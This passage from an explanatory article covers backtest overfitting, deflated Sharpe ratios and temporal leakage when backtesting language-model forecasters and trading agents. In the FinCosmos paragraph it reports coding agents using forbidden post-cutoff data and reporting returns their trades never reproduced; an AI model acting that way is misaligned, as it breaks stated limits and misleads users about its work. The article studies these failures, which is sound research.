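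### Accurate predictions with little value

Similar methods work when predictions influence outcomes. Perdomo proves that such outcomes are always predictable, counting predictions as accurate if they are *indistinguishable* from the truth. This means that no test in a chosen set can tell the real outcomes from fake ones drawn at random with the predicted probabilities, even when the test uses each case's recorded facts and prediction.

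A learner can find such predictions efficiently by running an online method that keeps its forecasts calibrated on any sequence, then picking at random one of the prediction rules the method used. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, as in ordinary statistics. The guarantee carries over to future cases only if people keep reacting to each prediction in the same way. Predictions may change outcomes, but they must not change the recorded facts about each case.

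These predictions can be almost worthless. In Perdomo's example, the forecast almost completely determines the event's probability. If the forecast is p, the true probability is p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and very slightly more will pass every test that varies smoothly with the forecast. The average squared error will be 0.25, which is about the worst possible here, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01.

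Suppose the event is a run on a bank. A forecast of 0 would leave a 1% chance of a run, and a forecast of 1 would create a 99% chance. Both forecasts have the same error, so choosing between them requires a judgement about which outcome is better.

### Low regret leads to stability

Farina and Perdomo's theorem on random mixtures of models also limits how far a mixture can be from performatively stable. If a learning method has external regret of at most R over T rounds, no single model can beat the mixture of its T models by an average of more than R/T on the data the mixture produces.

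The proof compares the mixture with any single rival. The rival's average advantage on the observed data is at most R/T, by the definition of regret. The rest of the difference is sampling error, which averages to zero because each observation came from the model in use at the time.

For the navigation app that retrains on all past days, the theorem limits the instability to (log T + 1)/T after T days. After a year, no fixed forecast could beat the mixture by more than 0.02 in squared error on the same traffic. A second version of the theorem allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, but it covers only past rounds.

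Stability and external regret have the same limitation, because both evaluate alternatives on data that the alternatives did not produce. The clinic that used B every month had no external regret, meaning that no fixed choice would have done better under the resistance the clinic had created. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions would also make stable solutions optimal.

### From the guarantee to next month's decisions

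Suppose a vendor says that its system had low regret over the past five years and will therefore make good decisions next month. The argument needs four premises:

1. The system did almost as well as the best fixed policy under the conditions that arose.
2. That fixed policy was good.
3. Conditions would have been much the same if the fixed policy had been in force.
4. Next month will resemble the five-year average.

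A regret bound supports only premise 1. The best policy on a poor list may still be bad. For example, if roadworks delay both of the van's routes by two hours, the driver can have zero regret and be late every day. The clinic shows how premise 3 can fail, and checking it requires evidence about how the environment reacts, such as results from long blocks of each policy. The bound doesn't support premise 4 because a limit on the total over 60 months doesn't limit the loss in the next month.

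The argument from 90% coverage has similar gaps. A hospital's forecast ranges can miss on 36 nights a year and still reach 90%, so they could miss every night in January, when flu fills its beds. Even if next month's ranges covered 90% of outcomes, a range of 0 to 500 admissions would not help managers decide how many nurses to schedule. Coverage also counts a miss by one patient the same as a miss by a hundred. The hospital should ask for coverage by month, the typical width of the ranges, and the cost of the staffing decisions based on them.

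Even coverage guarantees that do not assume a stable environment depend on timely feedback. Gibbs and Candès designed their method for settings where each outcome is known before the next forecast. A lender that makes two-year loans would wait up to two years for its first full set of outcomes, and a recession could begin and end in that time. Any coverage guarantee would also apply only to the applicants the lender approved.

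## Backtests and the number of strategies tried

Traders usually get feedback sooner than lenders do. Markets record prices every day, so an investor can test a new idea immediately on decades of data. A *backtest* simulates how a system would have performed on historical data. In finance, it applies a strategy's rules to past prices and adds up the profits and losses they would have produced.

A backtest can estimate the profit from trades an investor never made, because the market records a share's price whether or not the investor bought it. The estimate is reliable only if those trades would not have changed the recorded prices. That is a reasonable assumption for a few hundred shares in a large company. But suppose a fund backtests a large purchase of a small company's shares at 20 dollars and a sale at 21, for a profit of 5%. If its own orders would have raised the average purchase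 price to 20.50 and lowered the average sale price to 20.50, it would have earned nothing.

Investors usually summarise a backtest by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average excess return (the return above that of a safe asset such as government debt) divided by the standard deviation of the excess returns. With q returns a year, the annual figure is

SR = (average excess return / standard deviation) × √q.

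A strategy that beats government debt by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

### How luck produces a high Sharpe ratio

Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its measured Sharpe ratio over y years will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Over five years that is 0.45, so the strategy has about a 2% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 0.9. But an analyst who tests 100 such strategies should expect about two to exceed 0.9, and will pick the best.

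Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a simple limit on how good the best one will look on average. To derive it, multiply each of the N measured Sharpe ratios by √y, so that each becomes a standard normal variable Zᵢ, and let M be the largest. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ Σᵢ E[e^(tZᵢ)] = N·e^(t²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). Dividing by √y to return to annual Sharpe ratios gives

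expected best Sharpe ratio ≤ √( (2 ln N) / y ).

For 100 strategies and five years, the limit is 1.36. This holds even if the strategies resemble each other. For independent strategies, Bailey and colleagues also give a closer approximation, m_N/√y, where

m_N ≈ (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

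| Independent unskilled strategies tried | Upper limit on expected best, five years | Closer approximation, five years | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.66 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.35 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The last column is the *minimum backtest length* for a Sharpe ratio of 1. For a Sharpe ratio of S, it is (m_N/S)², which is less than (2 ln N)/S². In a backtest shorter than the minimum, the best of N unskilled strategies would have a Sharpe ratio above S on average. Despite the name, a backtest of the minimum length is still poor evidence. The best of 45 unskilled strategies tried on five years of data will have a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, so a reported ratio of 1 after that search is almost no evidence of skill. Bailey and colleagues therefore call the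 minimum length necessary but not sufficient.

The number of trials grows quickly with a strategy's complexity. Seven yes-or-no settings allow 128 versions, and if these were independent, the best would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 on one year of data. Investors usually can't correct for this because analysts almost never report how many versions they tried. Bailey and colleagues compare the omission to a fraud in which a manager tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month, the manager repeats this with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, one recipient in 1,024 has received ten correct forecasts in a row.

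### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction for investors who do know the number of trials. It also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the hurdle, SR₀ = √V × m_N, where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. This is the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would reach on average.
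2. Subtract the hurdle from the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio, and divide by the standard error of that Sharpe ratio.
3. Convert the result into a probability with the normal distribution function Φ.

With T returns, and Sharpe ratios measured per period instead of per year,

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4) ).

Here g₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and g₄ is their kurtosis, which is high when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis can both make a Sharpe ratio less certain than it looks.

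Suppose a strategy shows an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. If it was the only one tried, the hurdle is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio is above 99.9%. If it was the best of 10 independent strategies, the deflated ratio is 96%, and for the best of 100 it is 79%. For the best of 1,000 it is 54%, which means the strategy's Sharpe ratio is barely higher than the average best result from 1,000 strategies with no skill.

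The 79% is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the hurdle would have scored lower than 1.5, not the probability that the strategy is skilled. A 95% threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio is demanding and would reject this strategy. An ordinary significance test that allowed for the 100 trials would narrowly accept it, because only about 4% of searches through 100 unskilled strategies would produce a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 or more.

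The correction can be large when many strategies are tried on little data. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested trading strategies over 139 days after recording 545 trials. The hurdle for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came close. Most of the trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so it is debatable how many should count toward the correction.

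Choosing N is also hard when the trials are correlated. In *VST* (2026), AI agents searched 852 candidate portfolios, and 47 beat the hurdle for 852 independent trials. Many of the portfolios were correlated, so the true hurdle was lower. The 20 selected portfolios had Sharpe ratios between 1.50 and 1.98 in development, but their median Sharpe ratio on held-out data was 0.71.

Automated searches at least make it easier to record how many strategies were tried. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which uses language models to search for strategies, logs every distinct strategy the search evaluates and takes N and V from that log rather than from the researcher's memory.

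### The probability of backtest overfitting

*Overfitting* means tuning a strategy to accidents of the past data instead of to a lasting pattern. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate how often choosing the best backtest would have led to a below-average choice. The method works as follows:

1. Make a table with a column of returns for every strategy tried and a row for every date.
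2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Take half of the blocks as the training set and the rest as the test set.
4. Find the strategy that did best on the training set, and see how it ranks among all the strategies on the test set.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of training blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) is the share of these splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the test set. Here is a small example that uses total profit instead of the Sharpe ratio:

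| Profit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Strategy B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Strategy C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Strategy D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

Strategy A would rank first in an ordinary backtest. There are six ways to choose two of the four years for training. In the three that include year 1, when A made all its profit, A ranks first in training but third of four on the other two years. In the other three, B ranks first in training and second on the other two years. The training winner falls in the bottom half in three of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is 50%.

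If none of the strategies has any skill and their results in different periods are unrelated, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) will also average about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything with a PBO above 5%.

"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" demonstrates the method on a trading rule with 8,800 possible combinations of entry day, holding period and other settings. On 1,000 days of random prices, the best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55%. With a real monthly pattern added to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio was 1.54, and the PBO fell to 13%. An investor who saw only the Sharpe ratios would have thought the two backtests about equally good.

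The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) can be misleadingly high or low. If all the strategies are equally good, the PBO will be high because the choice between them is a matter of luck. An analyst can lower it by adding strategies that are bound to fail or by leaving out the failures that resembled the winner. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for strategies with a low PBO, since that would overfit the PBO instead.

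### What happened after the backtest

The theory predicts that chosen strategies will disappoint, and three large studies confirm it.

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) studied 888 algorithms that users had written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform for trading strategies. Each had at least six months of data from after the backtest. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

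Noise in the later results explains part of this failure. Over six months, luck alone gives an annualised Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them perfectly would still explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. But noise can't explain all of the failure, because a machine-learning model combining many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation for algorithms not used to train it. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were more informative than the Sharpe ratio.

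Professionals did little better. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had promoted to clients. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 in live use, with a median deterioration of 73%. Only 18 of the strategies matched their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live periods 4.6 years, so these results are much less noisy than Quantopian's. According to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the 215 were the strategies with enough data to analyse from a database of about 3,000.

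The third study, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016), examined 97 company characteristics that earlier papers had found to predict share returns. For each one, it simulated buying the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the 20% with the lowest. These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month over the periods the original papers studied. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

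So the average predictor kept slightly under half of its original return. The banks' strategies did worse, though the two figures are not directly comparable because one measures returns and the other Sharpe ratios.

### Four causes of decay

A strategy can do worse than its backtest for several reasons, which call for different remedies. They also predict different patterns:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
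|---|---|
| Selection of lucky results | Returns fall as soon as new data begin, and fall more after longer searches |
| Changed markets | Returns fall around the same date for many strategies, published or not |
| Other traders' response | Returns fall after others learn of the strategy, especially where trading is cheap |
| Omitted costs | Simulated returns hold up, but real accounts earn less |

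Wiecki and colleagues found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reports a similar pattern in the bank strategies, where the Sharpe ratios of the most complex deteriorated by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. Complex strategies have more settings to adjust, which suggests that the difference came from selecting the best backtest, although they may also be more sensitive to changes in the market.

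McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall before publication as an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some traders will have heard of a finding before a journal printed it. Selection may explain even less, since average returns in the first 12 months after the original data ended were about the same as before, whereas a purely lucky result should disappear immediately. They caution that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

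**Other traders' response.** Selection can't easily explain why the drop in returns grew from 26% before publication to 58% after it, since both figures come from data that the original researchers had not used. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who read the research and traded on it. After publication, trading volume in the relevant shares rose, as did bets against the shares that the research predicted would do badly. Returns after publication were also lower for portfolios of shares that are cheap and safe to trade. The published finding is therefore a performative prediction that tends to defeat itself.

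*Why and how systematic strategies decay* puts more weight on selection. Year of publication alone explained 30% of the variance in how much published strategies' Sharpe ratios fell, with larger falls for strategies published later. That could reflect either selection or faster copying, but the other important variables, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a predictor, were directly related to overfitting. The two studies don't really conflict, because one separates the causes by when returns fell and the other compares which strategies lost most.

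McLean and Pontiff checked whether returns had declined everywhere, for example because trading became cheaper. They compared each predictor with the others in the same month and still found a 53% drop after publication. The bank study has no comparable check. Its live periods averaged 4.6 years and ended by March 2015, so they mostly cover the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. LeCompte accepts that market adaptation may explain part of the deterioration.

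Omitted costs can't explain McLean and Pontiff's result, because the two researchers left trading costs out of their returns in all three periods. Those costs would still have reduced what an investor earned in each period. To isolate the effect of omitted costs, a fund can run the backtest over dates when it actually traded and compare the simulated trades with its account. The software also needs checking, because *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) shows that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even if the strategy passes every correction for multiple trials.

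### Backtests as a filter

After these results, one user on Quantopian's forum suggested ignoring backtests altogether. Wiecki and his co-author Jessica Stauth disagreed, saying that backtests help discard clearly unprofitable ideas, find programming errors, and check whether a strategy is built as intended, for instance that it doesn't depend on the whole market rising. *Backtesting and Validation* describes backtests as a way to screen strategies, not to predict how they will perform.

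This defence seems right, because selection and omitted costs both tend to make backtests look too good. If a strategy loses money even after its designer has chosen the best settings, it will probably lose money in use. But the filter can also reject good strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which many investors would be glad to have, has a 13% chance of losing money in a five-year backtest.

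Stricter filters discard more good strategies. If an analyst tries 100 worthless strategies, the best is expected to show a five-year Sharpe ratio of 1.13 by luck alone. If the analyst requires a higher ratio than that, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has only about an 8% chance of passing. Investors have traditionally cut reported Sharpe ratios by half. Harvey and Liu (2013) propose basing the cut on the number of tests instead, which is better in principle but requires an honest count of those tests.

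Weak strategies can also be valuable in combination. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* describes a later study of 349 bank strategies with a live Sharpe ratio of 0.88 and an excess return of 0.80% a year. Those figures imply a standard deviation of less than 1%, so they must describe a diversified mix of strategies rather than a typical one.

### Testing for a regime that has not happened

Many analysts try to avoid overfitting with *walk-forward testing*. They fit a strategy to the data up to some date, simulate trading it for the next few months, then move the date forward and repeat. Like prequential evaluation, this never uses later data to make an earlier decision. But an analyst who tests 100 strategies this way and reports the best still has the same selection problem.

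Holding back the last few years for a single final test has similar weaknesses. Bailey and colleagues point out that an experienced researcher already knows roughly what happened in those years. Someone who remembers the 2008 crisis can design a strategy that avoids bank shares in 2008, and so can a language model whose training data covered the crisis. Holding back recent data also means fitting the strategy without the observations most likely to resemble the future.

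Cross-validation, which includes the PBO method, makes fuller use of the data by using every block for both training and testing, but all the blocks come from the same history. Suppose a strategy earns 10% in years when interest rates fall and loses 10% when they rise, and the analyst's 20 years of data contain only falling rates. The strategy could win on every training set and every test set, with a PBO of zero, and then lose money in the first year of rising rates. Walk-forward testing would give it the same perfect record. The analyst could find the weakness only by asking why the strategy makes money, or by testing it on data from an earlier period or another country in which rates rose.

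The cleanest test of a strategy uses data that don't exist yet. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. The strategy can't be fitted to such a test, but the test is slow. Six months is far too short to tell a good Sharpe ratio from luck. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs nearly four years before its expected result is significantly above zero at the usual 5% level. During those years the market may change, or other traders may copy the strategy.

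## Backtesting models that may already know the outcome

Waiting years for new data is especially unattractive for AI systems because developers replace them every few months, so researchers backtest them instead. They give a language model a past date, ask it to forecast or trade as if that date were today, and compare its answers with what happened. But if the model's training data includes text written after that date, the model may already contain the answers. *Temporal leakage* occurs when information from after the simulated decision date enters a backtest.

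### How the future gets in

A model can know the outcome most directly through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, asked three leading models 2,000 questions about financial markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as NVIDIA's closing price on a given day. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how shares reacted to events. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably help. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an experiment in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Instructing it to disregard later knowledge made no difference.

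Search results can also leak the outcome to a model being backtested. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020. One result had the wrong date. Another was an article about the Electoral College, which has little to do with 6 January unless you know about the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology. Those pages may well be old, but today's search engine chose and ranked them, so removing pages that mention later events would not solve the problem.

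The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could know the answer in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset allowed this kind of deduction, and at least 10% in another. If the 3.8% in the first dataset are otherwise typical, answering them perfectly would lower a forecaster's average error by only 3.8%.

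Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be much worse. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. In the dataset that included this question, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that such flaws inflated any published result.

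Researchers try to avoid leakage by testing a model only on events after its *training cutoff*, the date its training text supposedly ends. That date can be wrong in either direction. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Ren and colleagues report an audit of six models from 2026 whose knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their vendors stated.

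AI agents that build their own backtests can introduce leakage too. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to find data on the web and backtest a strategy for a simulated investor, using nothing from after a set date. The agents delivered the strategy the investor wanted in only 25 of 120 sessions. In 10 of those 25, they used data from after that date, and in another, the backtest itself had look-ahead bias. In the remaining 14, the agents never delivered trades that reproduced the returns they reported.

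### Why scores alone cannot reveal leakage

The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and treats better scores before the cutoff as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't work by itself, because a backtest score mixes three things:

- *Skill* is the forecasting ability that the test is meant to measure.
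- *Recency* is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close an event is to the cutoff. A model whose training ended in June knows more about the state of the world in July than in December.
- *Leakage* is information about the outcome itself.

A model can score better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones because the answers leaked into its training data or because its knowledge was less out of date. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in squared error relative to the crowd's forecasts. For comparison, always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. The usual check, which treats better scores on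 earlier questions as a sign of leakage, would have wrongly flagged all four models.

Equal scores before and after a model's cutoff don't rule out leakage. The earlier questions may have been harder for the model, and leakage may have raised its scores on them enough to hide the difference.

To state the problem exactly, let x be what is known about a question's difficulty, such as the crowd's forecast, and let g be the time from the cutoff to the date the question resolves, which is negative for earlier questions. Then

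m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g).

Here m is the model's measured average squared error, m₀ is the error it would have had using only legitimate information, and L is the improvement from leakage. After the cutoff, L is zero, so m₀ equals m. Before the cutoff, researchers see only the difference between m₀ and L. The legitimate error m₀ could be anything from m up to 1, the largest possible squared error. The average inflation B can therefore take any value in the range

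0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m | g < 0].

If a model's average error on events before its cutoff is 0.10, leakage may have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.90. We could reasonably assume that without leakage the model would do at least as well as someone who always answers 50%, which reduces the upper limit to 0.15. Even then, the model's error without leakage could be as high as 0.25, two and a half times the measured error. As with the lender's declined applicants, adding more cases does not narrow the range.

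### Why a little leakage matters

Leaked information may only nudge a forecast towards the truth. Zhang and Stadie model this as

P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY,

where P₀ is the forecast from legitimate information, Y is the outcome (1 or 0), and w is the share of the distance to the outcome that the leak covers. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the original one, so the squared error falls from b₀ to (1 − w)²b₀. The improvement is

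b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w).

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome, it gives w(2 − w) of the improvement in squared error that complete memorisation would give. When w is one-half, that is 75%. Suppose a model without the leak would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to 100% raises it to 70%, and the error falls to 0.09.

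If the model would have given the correct outcome a 90% probability without leakage, its squared error would have been 0.01, and even complete memorisation could reduce the error only by that amount. Leakage therefore matters most for events that were hard to predict, which are also the ones where a good score looks most impressive.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of a language model on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of text), except that only one copy's text included the real outcomes of 988 forecasting questions, given in invented news reports. The other copy saw the reports without the outcomes. A single report with the outcome reduced the squared error by about 0.01, and 64 reports reduced it by 0.063. With 64 reports, the reduction was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 for the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these results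 well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

### Two ways to measure the leak

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest. One source is an accurate cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, whereas memorised outcomes stop there. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff therefore measures the leakage just before it:

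J(x) = (error just after the cutoff) − (error just before it) = L(x, 0⁻).

This provides little evidence about questions that resolved long before the cutoff. It can also miss leakage if news takes months to enter the training data, or if an outcome was practically certain before it became official.

The other source is a *clean control*, a second model that can't have memorised any of the outcomes in the test. Here is an invented example:

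| Average squared error | Questions before the first model's cutoff | Questions after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Clean control | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The control's error rose by 0.05 without any leakage. If recency affects both models equally, the other 0.03 of the first model's rise is leakage, and its corrected error on the earlier questions is 0.13. The control can be less accurate overall, but recency must affect its accuracy in the same way. A very weak model with an error of 0.25 in both periods would make the first model's entire 0.08 rise look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie saw this kind of error when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as a control. That choice raised the estimated leakage for one model to 0.055, although a better-matched control showed no significant leakage.

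The planted leaks also revealed a weakness in the first method. The error of the model given the leaked outcomes jumped by 0.052 at the simulated cutoff, but its true average gain on the leaked questions was 0.024. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no". The model became more likely to answer "no", which made it less accurate on later questions and enlarged the jump. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, not as the gain on each leaked question.

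They then applied both methods to leading models. On forecasting questions, only GPT-5.5 had a significant jump at its own cutoff, of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). That comparison used forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes existed, but it had only 60 questions from before the cutoff. It also assumes that the official cutoff is correct to within about a month, which the audit reported by Ren and colleagues gives some reason to doubt. Shifting the assumed date mostly gave results consistent with those for the official date.

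The other models showed no significant leakage, but these tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.11. They could easily miss even the gain of about 0.04 from planting 16 reports per question.

### Trading agents after the cutoff

Li and colleagues tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, over two six-month periods, one in 2021, well before the model's training cutoff, and one in late 2024, well after it. In the second period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were recognising patterns from their training data instead of forecasting.

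The fall alone doesn't establish this, because the market also changed. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, raise this objection to any comparison of earlier and later periods. Li and colleagues anticipated part of it by choosing periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.8% and 13.4%. But equal market returns don't make two periods equally easy to trade. Different companies may have led the rise, or prices may have followed clearer trends in one period.

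Luck is another possible explanation, since six months is very short for estimating a Sharpe ratio. The five agents also shared one model and the same two periods, so their results are closer to one comparison than to five independent ones. The bank strategies in the previous section used no language model, and their Sharpe ratios still typically fell by 73% in live use.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues altered the news, prices and other inputs that the agents received about ten well-known companies, and between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This suggests that the inputs influenced the predictions less than they should have. The result is consistent with memorisation, but also with agents simply favouring famous technology companies.

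Comparison with a model that cannot have seen the outcomes gives a better idea of how much leakage matters. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of models with one version for each year, trained only on text available by then. A strategy based on its predictions had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. So at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was probably genuine. The share could be higher, because the unrestricted models may also have been more capable.

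Retraining a leading model for every year of a backtest would be extremely expensive. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) propose a correction that avoids this. They run the model once with the financial data for a given date, and once with only the company's name, the date and a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers. They subtract some of the second result from the first. In tests on five fairly small models, the correction cut one model's average return for 2010 to 2020 by 67%. For the three larger models, it barely changed results in 2025, when there should have been little or nothing to remember. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the method removed all of the leakage, or that it removed nothing else.

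### Eighteen trading studies

Temporal leakage is only one of the problems in this literature. Xu and colleagues checked 18 studies of language models in trading against six threats to validity, which gave 108 judgements. They recorded whether each study reported enough to address each threat:

| Threat | Studies it applied to | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
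| Information that was not yet available | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Outcomes in the model's memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets using later knowledge | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection of the best version, and variation between runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Too few market regimes | 14 | 4 or 6 | 6 or 8 | 2 |

The last row has two sets of figures because the number of studies that fully address the threat is four in the review's text and six in its table. The standard was low either way, since a study needed only to report separate results for at least two defined market periods.

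Some backtests use information from the test period in ways that are easy to miss. The FinCon paper considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. An investor at the start of the test could not have known which companies would qualify. The FinMem paper chose its agent's attitude to risk by which setting earned the most during the test. It also ran the system five times, but repeating a run does not correct for choosing the setting that way.

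Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies to cover different designs, so the counts don't show how common these problems are in the field. They also judged only what each study reported, and a study that doesn't report its trading costs may still have calculated them properly. The counts also don't measure how much any return was inflated.

### A backtest without tomorrow's news

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to prevent several of these problems. It covers a crash and rebound in 2020, a falling market in 2022 and a rising one in 2026. Agents trade the stocks of 56 large American companies once every five trading days and see only headlines published before each decision.

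Wang tests how much that timing can matter. The test uses a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good news about profits and bets against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with that day's 4 p.m. closing price. With that method, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang used the publication times and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

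The benchmark also tests for leaks in its own code. It replays an agent's recorded decisions in a market where random data replace everything after a chosen day. If anything shown to the agent up to that day changes, future information must have leaked in. The test caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, provided the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions.

To reduce the effect of memory, the benchmark runs each period both with real company names and with the names and dates hidden. Wang found evidence of this memory by asking one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual movements was 0.69. For periods after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 and not significantly above zero.

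Wang ran six models a total of 91 times. In the rising market of 2026, no model averaged a return above 8.1% with names hidden, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1%. In 2022 all six lost less than that fund, mainly because they held much of their money in cash. Ranking the models by raw returns would have made the same cautious agents look poor in 2026 and skilful in 2022.

Wang therefore calculated each run's *alpha*, the part of its return not explained by its exposure to the whole market and to small, growth and recently rising companies. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the result. The agents' individual trades did about as well as trades in random companies from the same sector on the same day.

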